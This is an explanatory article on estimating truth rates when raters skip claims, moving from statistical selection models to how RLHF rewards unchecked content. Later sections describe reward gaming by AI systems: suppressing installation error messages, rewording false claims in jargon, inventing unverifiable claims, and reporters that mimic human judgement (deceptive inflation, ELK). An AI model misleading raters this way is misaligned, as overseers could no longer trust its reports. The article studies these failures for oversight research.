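Filling in each blank once, known as single imputation, also hides uncertainty. The completed dataset appears to have 1,000 verdicts, but 300 of them are guesses, and an ordinary confidence interval treats them all alike. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in the blanks many times:

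1. Draw a plausible truth rate for hard claims, given that 84 of the 100 rated ones were true. It might be 81% one time and 88% the next.
2. Mark each unrated claim true or false at random, using that rate as the chance of "true".
3. Calculate the truth rate of all 1,000 claims.
4. Repeat, then average the results and use their spread to measure the uncertainty due to the missing verdicts.

In the example, 95% of the results would fall between about 85% and 90%. This range correctly reflects the small number of rated hard claims, but it excludes the truth rate of 78% because all the draws come from what raters said about claims they chose to judge.

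A more sophisticated predictor would have the same difficulty if its training data came only from those raters. They judged 16 false hard claims and skipped 144, and the skipped claims may look quite different from the judged ones. For instance, a predictor could learn that invented dosages are usually false only if raters had marked some invented dosages as false.

The raters' choice of claims wouldn't bias a language model that learned pharmacology from textbooks in this way. If the model correctly predicted which unrated claims were true, the estimate would fall to 78%. But the analyst can use the ratings to test its accuracy only on claims that raters judged, and it may be more accurate on those familiar claims than on obscure ones.

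Using the same ratings to train a predictor and to check it causes another error. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) showed this with house-price data. They trained a predictor on 2,000 labelled cases and reused 1,000 of those cases to correct its errors. For three of the four quantities they estimated, only about half of the resulting 90% confidence intervals contained the true value. When they kept the training cases separate, about 90% did.

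### Combining weights with predictions

An analyst who is unsure of both the weights and the predictions can combine them in a doubly robust estimate. For each claim, let m be the predicted chance that it is true and π the estimated chance that raters judge it. As before, T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and S is 1 for a rated claim and 0 for an unrated one. The estimate is the average over all claims of

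m + (S / π) × (T − m).

For an unrated claim, S is 0, so only the prediction remains. For a rated claim, the formula adds the prediction's error, weighted so that it also represents the errors on similar unrated claims.

Suppose the predictor correctly gives easy claims a 90% chance of being true but gives hard claims 95%, which is too high. The average prediction is 92%. The predictions imply 95 true claims among the 100 rated hard claims, but raters found only 84. With a weight of 4, the difference of 11 becomes 44 out of 1,000 claims, or 4.4 percentage points, and subtracting it gives an estimate of 87.6%. Now suppose the predictor gives hard claims an 84% chance, matching the rated ones, but the analyst wrongly believes that raters judged half of all hard claims and sets the weight at 2. The estimate is still 87.6%, because the prediction errors on the rated hard claims add up to zero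 whatever the weight.

The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are right. As Song and colleagues point out, this guarantee holds when ratings are missing at random and there is overlap. In the example, ratings are not missing at random, so the estimate settles on 87.6% instead of 78%. The method protects against mistakes in modelling the observed data, but the problem here lies in the missing ratings.

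Prediction-powered inference, the subject of Song and colleagues' article, is closely related to these methods. It takes machine predictions for a large set of cases and uses a smaller set of reliable labels to correct the predictions' average error. Song and colleagues name ratings of factuality as one possible use. The original version assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample, a stricter assumption than missing at random. If predictions are more accurate on labelled cases than on unlabelled ones, the correction is too small.

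To test what happens when labels are missing not at random, Song and colleagues took 46,418 records with known house prices and hid most of the prices. They made expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as cheaper ones to keep their label. All the methods they tried, including an ordinary analysis of the labelled cases alone, gave biased estimates of how prices relate to income and other features. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. Some estimates were close to the truth by coincidence, but an analyst without the hidden prices couldn't have told which ones.

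### Sensitivity analysis

The methods so far all assume that rated and unrated hard claims are alike. Sensitivity analysis varies that assumption to measure how much the answer changes. Among the rated hard claims, 84 are true and 16 are false, so the odds of truth are 84/16, or 5.25. The analyst can suppose that the odds among unrated hard claims are lower by some factor, convert those odds back to a percentage, and add up the claims.

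| Odds of truth among unrated hard claims | Unrated hard claims that are true | Truth rate of all 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Same as among rated ones | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| 2 times lower | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| 5 times lower | 51.2% | 77.8% |

The actual factor in the example is 4.8, but this can't be determined from the ratings, so someone has to decide which factors are plausible. The factor also equals the odds that raters judge a true hard claim divided by the odds that they judge a false one. This helps because people who have watched raters at work may have a better sense of that ratio than of how often unchecked claims are true.

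The analyst can sometimes reach a conclusion without choosing an exact factor. The plain model from the earlier comparison has a truth rate of 85%, with every claim rated. The truth rate of the technical model that wrote the 1,000 claims falls below 85% once the factor exceeds about 1.7. A developer choosing between the models therefore only has to judge whether the odds of truth are at least 1.7 times lower among unrated hard claims than among rated ones. This is much easier than estimating the exact factor, though people may still disagree.

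Frauen and colleagues list sensitivity analysis among the tools that could help researchers interpret preference data when the standard assumptions fail. They present this as a research agenda rather than an established practice.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed estimating the strength of the selection from the data. The classic problem concerned the wages of married women, which economists observe only for those who have a job. Women with little schooling are more likely to take a job if they can expect good pay. *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (Cook, Lee and Newberger, 2021) explains that data on working women therefore overstate what women with little schooling would earn on average, and understate the effect of education.

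Heckman's model has two equations, one for whether a case is observed and one for its outcome. In terms of claims, they are

s* = zγ + u (the claim is rated if s* is above zero),

y* = xβ + ε (the outcome).

Here s* is a claim's hidden tendency to be rated. It depends on recorded features z, such as difficulty, with weights γ, and on unrecorded influences u, such as whether the rater recognises the claim. The outcome y* likewise depends on features x, with weights β, and on unrecorded influences ε. The model assumes that u and ε follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, ratings are missing at random given the recorded features. If ρ is positive, claims that raters are more inclined to judge than the features suggest also tend to have better outcomes.

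Heckman, in *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979, reprinted in 2013), showed that selection bias can be understood as the effect of a variable left out of the analysis. Under his assumptions, the average outcome among observed cases is

xβ + ρ σ_ε λ(zγ), where λ(zγ) = φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ).

Here σ_ε is the standard deviation of ε, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The ratio λ = φ/Φ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the missing variable. It is large for cases that were unlikely to be observed. For example, λ is about 1.27 for a claim with a 25% chance of being rated and about 0.20 for one with a 90% chance.

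In the method's first step, the analyst uses all cases, observed or not, to estimate each one's chance of being observed, and calculates λ from it. In the second, the analyst fits the outcome equation to the observed cases with λ as an extra variable. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ_ε, so the analyst can estimate the selection from the data. Analysts can also fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood. *Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) reports that in 1976 the two-step method cost $15 in computing time and maximum likelihood cost $700, but cost is no longer a reason to prefer the two-step method.

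Modelling selection can change a study's conclusion. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) describes research on whether scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, predict graduation. Studies of students within colleges found that the scores predicted graduation poorly. But those students had already passed through several stages of selection, from applying to enrolling. When researchers modelled these stages together with graduation, the SAT score became a strong predictor.

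Truth is a yes-or-no outcome, so claims need a different version of the model, which Wynand van de Ven and Bernard van Praag introduced in 1981. It treats a claim as true if y* is above zero. Each claim then falls into one of three categories, and the model gives a probability for each:

- rated and true: Φ₂(zγ, xβ; ρ)
- rated and false: Φ₂(zγ, −xβ; −ρ)
- unrated: Φ(−zγ)

Φ₂ is the two-dimensional version of Φ, for two quantities with the stated correlation. The analyst finds the values of γ, β and ρ that make the observed categories most probable.

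For the 400 hard claims, that search has no unique answer. Raters marked 21% of them true and 4% false, and left 75% unrated. Since the three shares must add up to 100%, they provide only two independent numbers, but the model has three unknowns: how readily raters judge hard claims, how often those claims are true, and ρ. Every value of ρ between −1 and 1 therefore fits perfectly. If ρ is 0, the overall truth rate is 87.6%, as with weighting. If ρ is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, it is about 84%, 78% or 71%. The estimate approaches the lower bound of 62.4% as ρ approaches 1, and the upper bound of 92.4% as ρ approaches −1.

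Cook and colleagues recommend trying several plausible values of ρ in such cases, which makes the model another form of sensitivity analysis. With more recorded features, the software may well return a single value of ρ. But unless one of those features affects selection and doesn't directly affect the outcome, that value comes from the assumption of normal distributions, which the analyst generally can't test.

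### A randomised time budget

Economists use the term "exclusion restriction" for the condition that a variable affects selection but not the outcome. For ratings, the analyst needs a variable that affects which claims raters judge but is unrelated to whether those claims are true. According to Toomet and Henningsen, such variables are rare because the two requirements tend to conflict. A rater's expertise, for example, affects which claims they judge. But if developers send specialists the questions on which models make the most mistakes, expertise is also correlated with whether the claims are true.

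A developer can create a suitable variable by randomising how much time raters have. Suppose the developer randomly splits 2,000 claims into two batches of 1,000. Raters of the first batch have little time and produce the ratings in the example. Raters of the second have more time and judge 850 claims, of which 714 are true. Because the split is random, the two batches have the same truth rate, apart from chance differences, which we can ignore here.

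The first benefit is narrower bounds. The second batch has 150 unrated claims, so its truth rate lies between 71.4% and 86.4%, compared with 62.4% to 92.4% for the first batch. The first batch's weighted estimate of 87.6% is above the new upper bound, so it must be wrong.

Results from the longer budget also show the direction of the selection. Raters again judge all 600 easy claims, of which 540 are true, which leaves 250 rated hard claims in the second batch, 174 of them true. The share of true claims among rated hard claims falls from 84% to 69.6%. If ratings were missing at random within hard claims, the two shares should have been about equal. A single batch is always compatible with ratings that are missing at random, but these two together are compatible with it only if hard claims were true less often in the second batch, which randomisation rules out.

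With both batches, the selection model no longer has more unknowns than data. Fitting it to all the hard claims together gives a ρ of about 0.58 and implies that 55% of them are true. The overall estimate is about 76%, close to the actual 78%. The two differ because the raters in the example don't follow normal curves. A real project would also have sampling error, and a small change in either batch could move the estimate by several points.

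Random assignment doesn't guarantee the exclusion restriction holds for the verdicts. More time doesn't affect whether a claim is true, but it can change raters' verdicts on it. Raters might look up a fact they would have misremembered, or feel obliged to guess after spending ten minutes on a sentence about liver enzymes. The share of claims marked true would then change for reasons unrelated to which claims raters judged. The narrower bounds have the same weakness because they assume every verdict is correct.

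### Critics and defenders

Statisticians and economists have long debated selection models. *A Note About Models for Selectivity Bias* (Little, 1985) is one early contribution. Much of the debate concerns how the models perform without an exclusion restriction or when the assumed normal distribution is wrong.

Toomet and Henningsen illustrate the first problem with 500 simulated cases, of which 328 were observed. The true ρ was −0.7. When one variable affected only selection, the model estimated ρ at −0.54, with a standard error of 0.15. When the same variable affected both selection and outcome, the estimate was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.73, which is compatible with almost any correlation. In the second case, λ was nearly a linear function of a variable already in the outcome equation, so the model could hardly separate their effects.

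This problem, called collinearity, is central to *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000), a survey of simulation studies. Puhani recommends checking for collinearity before choosing a method. Where there is none, maximum likelihood is preferable to Heckman's two-step method, though that also gives reasonable results. Where collinearity is a problem, the discussion-paper version, *Foul or Fair?* (Puhani, 1997), concludes that ordinary regression on the observed cases alone is the most robust of the simple methods. For the 1,000 claims, that would mean returning to an estimate of 87.6%, which is stable but has the bias that the selection model was supposed to remove.

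A wider range in the selection variable can make up for a missing exclusion restriction. When Toomet and Henningsen let their variable run from −5 to 5 instead of from 0 to 1, their estimate of ρ was −0.77, with a standard error of only 0.09. The simulated cases at one end of this range were almost always observed, so selection could not distort them. Selection does not distort easy claims either, since raters judge all of them. But an analyst can infer the truth rate of hard claims from easy ones only by knowing how truth varies with difficulty.

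For the second problem, Toomet and Henningsen used a related model with two outcomes and replaced the normal distribution with a strongly lopsided one. Even with an exclusion restriction, the model often failed to reach a solution. In the solution they show, the estimated effects of the explanatory variables were 0.92 and 1.12, close to the true value of 1, but one baseline level was estimated at −0.71 instead of 0. Such an error may be tolerable when estimating the effect of schooling on wages, but it matters more for a truth rate, which is itself an average level.

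Defenders reply that the method usually works better than this. Cook and colleagues say that in simulations it commonly performs surprisingly well without normal distributions, as long as there is a valid exclusion restriction. They also mention later methods that don't assume normality but still need an exclusion restriction. Leaving a variable out of the outcome equation just to create one can produce worse estimates than ordinary regression. The two sides therefore partly agree, since the evidence on both favours finding a credible exclusion restriction first.

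Even a well-specified model can mislead if the software stops too early, because the likelihood may have several peaks and the software may not reach the highest. Cook and colleagues cite a review that found several published estimates that were not at the highest peak. Toomet and Henningsen found a better-fitting solution to a textbook example by starting the search from different values. Winship and Mare advise stating the assumptions about selection openly and reporting results from a variety of methods. For the 1,000 claims, reporting 87.6% beside 84% and 78% would at least show readers that the answer depends on the method.

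### Omitted exam answers

Researchers in educational testing have also developed selection models, to handle questions that exam candidates leave blank. Most international studies of student achievement have treated omitted answers either as wrong or as missing, according to *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)* (2010). Counting omissions as wrong denies credit to a cautious candidate who knew the answer, while ignoring them lets candidates raise their scores by skipping difficult questions.

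Item response theory offers a third approach by estimating ability and the tendency to answer together. In a simple version, candidate j faces question i, and

P(correct answer) = σ(θⱼ − bᵢ),

P(any answer) = σ(ξⱼ − cᵢ).

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model. θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, ξ is the candidate's tendency to answer, and c measures how strongly the question discourages people from trying. The model allows θ and ξ to be correlated. If candidates who skip many questions also do worse on the ones they answer, the fitted model gives lower ability estimates to people who skip a lot.

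Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, developed a procedure of this kind, used simulations to test how much it reduces bias, and applied it to a medical scale of disability. Glas and Pimentel (2006), in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*, found in simulations that ignoring selective omissions significantly increased estimation errors, and that adding a model of the omissions largely solved the problem. Glas, Pimentel and Lamers, in *Nonignorable data in IRT models*, extended the approach to graded answers and to background information about the candidates. Another option is to group candidates by how many questions they omitted and let the groups differ in ability. The 2010 report compared this option with the models above.

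Adapting the idea to AI answers requires several raters per claim. Each claim then takes the place of a candidate, with its own chance of being true and its own tendency to attract verdicts. Suppose five raters see every hard claim, and 90% of the claims that all five judge are true, compared with 75% of those that two judge and 65% of those that only one judges. A joint model would fit this trend and predict an even lower truth rate for claims that nobody judged. With a single rater per claim, there would be no trend to fit, because each claim would have either one verdict or none. Even with several raters, the prediction for claims with no verdicts is an extrapolation, and the trend might flatten or reverse.

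In *Non-ignorable missingness item response theory models for choice effects in examinee-selected items*, Liu and Wang study tests in which candidates must choose a fixed number of questions to answer from a set. They argue that standard models fail when the choice is related to the missing answers, and propose a model with two dimensions. Raters who choose which parts of an AI answer to judge resemble these candidates, except that nobody tells them how many parts to choose.

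How well such models work depends on the reason for the blanks. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* distinguishes omissions that depend on a candidate's general tendency to omit, on the answer to the particular question, or on both. It warns that users may overestimate how well the available methods perform. The two equations above cover only a general tendency. Given ξ and c, the answer a candidate would have given has no further influence on whether they leave a blank. This would fit a rater who is reluctant to judge anything technical, but not one who judges a technical claim only after recognising it as true, because then the claim's truth determines whether it gets a rating.

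## What a model learns when part of its answer goes unjudged

In the earlier examples, the ratings did not change the 1,000 claims. When developers train a model on the ratings, its answers shift towards whatever scores well, which can make them easier or harder to check. Training then partly determines u, the share of unrated claims. The developers' rule for blanks therefore affects what the model writes as well as how they measure it.

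### What each rule for blanks rewards

Let c be the credit for an unrated claim, which is 1 if developers count blanks as true and 0 if they count them as false. With τ₁ again standing for the truth rate of rated claims, the model's score is

score = (1 − u) τ₁ + u c.

This formula doesn't include the truth rate of the unrated claims, so a model gains nothing by getting them right. If τ₁ stays the same, making more of an answer uncheckable raises the score when c is above τ₁ and lowers it when c is below. When developers leave blanks out, the score is just τ₁, which doesn't depend directly on u but rises whenever a false claim moves from the part raters can check to the part they can't.

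The table compares five versions of an answer about warfarin. The original makes ten claims. The rater can check eight, seven of which are true, and skips the other two, which are technical and both true.

| Version of the answer | Truth rate | Score if blanks are left out | Score if blanks count as true | Score if blanks count as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 87.5% | 90% | 70% |
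| False claim corrected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| False claim reworded in jargon | 90% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Five invented technical claims added | 60% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| Both technical claims removed | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

If developers leave blanks out or count them as true, putting the mistake into jargon gives the answer the same score as correcting it. Inventing five technical claims doesn't change the score when developers leave blanks out, and raises it when they count blanks as true. Counting blanks as false removes the gain from both tricks, but removing the original answer's two true technical claims then raises its score the most, and those may be the claims the patient most needs. Scoring the number of true claims instead of their share only partly solves this problem, because the original would score 7 with or without the technical claims, so the model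 would still have no reason to include them.

When jargon and correction earn the same reward, training favours whichever the model already produces more often, even if it has no intention to mislead. In the formula for the ideal end point of RLHF, two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as before training. Suppose 90% of the starting model's answers state the mistake plainly, 8% obscure it and 2% correct it, and that obscuring and correcting each earn three more points of reward than stating it plainly. With β at 1, the shares after training are 31%, 55% and 14%. Corrections have become more common, but more than half of the answers now contain a mistake the rater can't see.

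The score would be correct if c equalled the fraction of unrated claims that are true, but developers don't know that fraction, and it can change during training.

### Raters who fill in the blanks themselves

A rater who scores a whole answer may score the unchecked parts by impression instead of giving them a fixed credit. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this kind of rater mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their set-up, an AI system takes a series of actions and the rater sees only some of what happens.

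Let s be the full sequence of events and G(s) its return, meaning its total value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that the sequence behind the observation was s′. They then value what they see at its expected return:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all sequences s′.

When the rater compares two sequences, their choice follows the Bradley–Terry model with G_obs as the reward. In effect, the rater fills in the missing information before choosing. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that RLHF with unlimited comparisons therefore learns G_obs instead of G if each sequence always produces the same observation.

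A policy is a rule by which the system chooses its actions. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π and J_obs(π) the average return as it appears to the rater. Developers want a high J, but training selects for a high J_obs. To describe how the two come apart, Lang and colleagues define two errors for each sequence:

- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

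A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it looks better to raters (its J_obs is higher) and they overrate it more (its average overestimation error is higher). The definition concerns only results, so it applies whether or not the system represents anything like an intention to deceive.

A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the reference policy's, meaning that raters underrate it less but it also achieves less. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but the research suffers because there is no time left to plan the next steps.

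Their main theorem compares a truly best policy that doesn't look best with a policy that only looks best. If observations are deterministic, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For every sequence, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, so J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. That can happen only if average overestimation rises or average underestimation falls.

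### Hidden errors in a log file

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system has to install a driver for a graphics chip and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the chip. The rater sees only the log. After installing the driver, the system can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If the CUDA installation fails with errors suppressed, the log looks the same as if the system had stopped after installing the driver.

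Installing the driver alone has a return of 1, and installing both programs has a return of 11. The return is −4 if CUDA fails visibly and −5 if the failure is hidden, if we set the penalty for hiding it at one point. The table gives average returns in two situations, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Choice after installing the driver | Even chance of success, 50% suspicion: actual | Same situation: as it looks | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: actual | Same situation: as it looks |
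|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

"Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver. At 50%, the rater values such a log at −2, halfway between 1 (no hidden failure) and −5 (a hidden failure). That is still better than −4 for a visible failure, so suppressing errors looks best to the rater, although showing them is better. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. The incentive to suppress errors disappears only when suspicion rises above five in six. Lang and colleagues trained small reward models on a simulated rater's choices, and the learned behaviour switched at the threshold they had calculated.

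More suspicion doesn't always help, however. When CUDA will probably fail, the system should stop after the driver, but a rater with 90% suspicion reads the short log as a likely cover-up. This leads to overjustification. Training selects an open attempt that will probably fail, and the actual return is −2.5 instead of 1.

A lay rater learns as little from the paragraph about liver enzymes as from the short log. A trusting rater gives credit to unsupported technical claims, much like a rule that counts blanks as true. A suspicious rater marks an answer down for including a correct claim they can't check. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose much more than correctness, which Lang and colleagues regard as evidence of behaviour consistent with deceptive inflation.

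The problem disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour and reasons perfectly about its likely results. The rater's mistakes about individual cases then cancel out on average, so J_obs equals J, just as the score is correct if the credit for blanks equals the share of unrated claims that are true. Lang and colleagues call such a rater unrealistic.

### When feedback determines the return

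Ordinary RLHF interprets feedback as if the rater saw everything, which causes much of the trouble. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what developers could learn if they knew the rater's belief B exactly. With unlimited comparisons, they would know how much the rater values each observation, up to a constant. They could then look for returns G that would produce those values.

Several different returns may fit. If G′ is the difference between two of them, leaving aside a constant, it must satisfy

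Σ B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every observation o.

Whatever the rater sees, the changes cancel out in the return they expect. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for the individual states in a sequence, because the paper assumes that G has this form. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. If this set contains only zero, feedback determines the return up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Otherwise, no amount of the same feedback can identify the right return.

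The CUDA example remains ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppressed errors. The ratings therefore determine only an average of the two returns, weighted by the rater's belief. Both returns are actually 11, but if the rater considers the two cases equally likely, returns of −89 for a normal installation and 111 for one with errors suppressed would fit the ratings just as well. A system trained on those numbers would suppress errors even though the developers had modelled the rater's beliefs perfectly.

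A second example, in which the system installs the programming language Python and then an add-on called NumPy, does not have this ambiguity. A log that shows only Python could mean that the system stopped there or that it installed NumPy without a message, but the developers can work out the value of each from other logs. To find the value of stopping, they take the value of installing Python and then failing with NumPy, and subtract the effect of a NumPy failure, which they know from runs without Python. They can then use the rater's average for the unclear log to find the value of installing NumPy without a message. This calculation depends on the return being a simple sum of rewards.

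Lang and colleagues simulated four settings of these tasks in which ordinary RLHF failed to choose the best policy. When they built the rater's beliefs into the training, it found the best policy in three settings and failed in one where ambiguity remained. Their theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, and they attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case in which some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does, so knowing the rater's beliefs isn't always enough to make training safer.

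In practice, nobody knows B exactly. The paper proves that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return. It also acknowledges that people don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events in a complicated environment, and suggests modelling their beliefs about a few important features instead.

### Raters who see everything but misunderstand it

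Lang and Forré (2025) took up that suggestion in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Their theory also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading an attempted mathematical proof without the skill to tell whether it is correct. The rater with the warfarin answer is closer to this case, because they can read every word.

The theory describes each piece of AI behaviour by the strength of certain features, such as correctness or simplicity. The true return is

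G = Σ (actual strength of feature) × (value of feature),

and the rater's score replaces the actual strengths with the strengths the rater believes are there. The values are the same in both sums. Developers who know what the rater believed can therefore try to work out the values from the scores and apply them to the actual features.

In one example, a rater scores four blocks of computer code. One has a security vulnerability that the rater doesn't notice, and the others have none. The scores therefore contain no information about how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, and are compatible even with a return that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the rater notices solves the problem.

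Suppose the rater gives 3 points to the block with the unnoticed vulnerability because they believe it is valid code with no other notable features. They give −7 to the fifth block, which differs only in that they noticed its vulnerability. The vulnerability must therefore be worth −10, so the correct score for the first block is also −7. Developers could correct the original mistake, even though the rater never did, because they knew what the rater had missed.

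For this to work without further assumptions, raters must notice each possible bad feature at least some of the time. Lang and Forré point out that this demands less than having raters understand everything. It also demands less than overlap between kinds of claims, since a rater who catches false statements about doctors' appointments shows a dislike of falsehood that might carry over to pharmacology. But someone or something still has to detect which pharmacology claims are false, and the theory assumes that the developers' model of the features can do this.

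Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a highly capable foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as features. A second version would stand in for the rater's understanding. It could be the same model instructed to read like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. Developers would use the ratings and this second version to learn the features' values, then apply those values to the capable version. The second version wouldn't need to copy the rater's concepts exactly, as long as it could express the same returns and scores and left no ambiguity.

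Lang and Forré report no experimental results for this proposal, and they describe the imitation of the rater's beliefs as its most speculative part. Instructing the model to imitate those beliefs might change what it writes without changing its internal activations. They cite research that could sometimes predict whether a statement was true from a model's activations, even when the model's output was false. If the model still represented a mistake that the rater had missed while it was imitating the rater, the training would wrongly treat the rater's approval as approval of the mistake.

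### Two rules that fit the same ratings

A model extrapolates when it applies values learned from behaviour that raters understood to behaviour they misunderstood. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined how this might go wrong. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and people judge the predicted video. Some actions might end with the diamond stolen and the camera tampered with so that it still shows the diamond in place.

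To predict that video correctly, the system may need internal information about the tampering. Developers could add a component, the reporter, that uses this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can give reliable answers only for simple cases, so developers would train the reporter on those and hope it also answers hard questions truthfully.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts what the system has inferred about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If people judged every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers in training and so have the same training error. They disagree when the tampering is too sophisticated for a person to recognise, because the human simulator then reports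 that the diamond is safe.

In the 1,000-claim example, raters correctly judged 700 claims. A reward model could reproduce all 700 judgments by approving claims that are true, or by approving claims that a lay reader would conclude are true. The first rule approves 156 of the 300 unrated claims, while the second might approve 250 because they sound plausible. The ratings don't show which rule the model has learned, just as they couldn't distinguish models of missing data that differed only in their predictions for the blanks.

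A truthful rule and a rule that imitates the raters match the verdicts equally well only if the raters make no mistakes. If the raters had misjudged 20 of the 700 claims, the truthful rule would match only 680 verdicts, while a perfect imitation of the raters would match all 700. Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside for most of their report because the problem remains even with perfect labels.

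### Is truthfulness the simpler rule?

When several rules fit equally well, which one a model learns isn't random, and there is reason to hope it would be the truthful one. According to *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, many optimists expect that some strategy will get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the training objective. The author has traditionally avoided the simplest version, fearing that the model would learn to game it.

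Christiano and colleagues explain why honesty might be simpler. A direct translator only has to locate each concept in information the system already has, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, including how their concepts relate. If a reward model already represents which way clarithromycin affects warfarin, looking that up could be easier than simulating a lay reader's reaction to the sentence. Developers could further favour direct translation by penalising complexity.

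One argument is that the difficulty of simulating people depends on how complicated their reasoning is, while the difficulty of translation also depends on the AI system's own concepts. A system that reasoned in terms of rigid bodies might be easy to translate. One that reasoned in terms of atoms or physical fields would need a much longer translation to answer how many people are in a room. As systems become larger and their concepts less familiar, simulating people could become simpler than translating.

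The translator may also have an advantage in speed, because it can reuse inferences the system has already made, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for each question. But if the training questions are easy for people to reason about, simulation may continue to take little computation while translation takes more and more. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive than their others, and they leave open whether carefully chosen difficult questions could make translation faster than simulation.

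Other proposals try to penalise the simulator for how it behaves. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider compatible with the video. Its answers would vary with the state without becoming more truthful.

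These replies show only that failure is possible. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they find one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that will work for any future system. They don't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. Lang and Forré cite encouraging work in which language models carried their skill at science questions over from easy examples to hard ones, but this doesn't rule out the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues.

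More direct evidence would come from cases where the developers know the truth but a rater would be fooled. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person secretly tamper with the vault, in a way that would mislead another person watching the video, and supply the correct answers. For medical claims, a pharmacist could label false statements that lay raters tend to believe. A reward model that imitated lay raters would do badly on these labels, but one that imitated a pharmacist would do well and could still approve errors that pharmacists miss. A labeller with more expertise or help from AI would label more cases reliably, but those labels wouldn't show what the model does in cases the labeller still can't judge.

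Developers can also compare answers to closely related questions. A reporter that describes tampering when it is obvious, but not in a nearly identical case where it is hard to see, may be simulating a person. Developers could test a reward model similarly by stating the same false claim about warfarin in plain words and in jargon, then checking whether only the plain version gets a low score. Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter trained to pass such tests might learn to keep its false answers consistent.

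## What annotation projects do with parts that raters cannot judge

Annotation projects usually set their rule for parts that raters cannot judge in the rating instructions, the rating form, or the data clean-up. They may leave these parts out, count them as good or as bad, give them partial credit, make the rater choose anyway, or discard the whole item. Many projects combine several of these methods.

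### Steps that are hard to verify

PRM800K is a public dataset of about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in AI-written solutions to mathematics problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used it to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Raters labelled steps positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contain only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step also had to bring the solution closer. Every other step was negative, so a correct step that was hard to verify got the same label as a false one.

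This rule is easier to defend in mathematics than in medicine. A model can often make a calculation checkable by splitting it into smaller steps, so the rule encourages it to show its working. A lay rater would need a pharmacology reference to check the claim about the liver enzyme, even if the model wrote it in shorter sentences. The PRM800K raters also knew the correct final answer to each problem, so they could be sure that a solution with a different answer contained a mistake.

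Raters working for Lightman and colleagues could flag a step they didn't know how to label, though they rarely did. They could also give up on a problem. Before training, the researchers discarded labels from unfinished tasks and labels used for quality control, which reduced the total from 1,085,590 to about 800,000. If raters mostly gave up on hard problems, the reward model learned from an easier set of problems than the raters were given.

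Most of the labels come from a second phase of the project, in which a task ended at the first negative step. Whether a later step got a label therefore depended on a recorded verdict, so the labels after an error are missing at random. But overlap fails, because no rater in that phase judged the steps after a mistake. This matters little in mathematics, where one wrong step is enough to invalidate a solution, but it would matter more in a medical answer, where a reader cannot infer from a false claim about bruising whether the claim about the enzyme is true.

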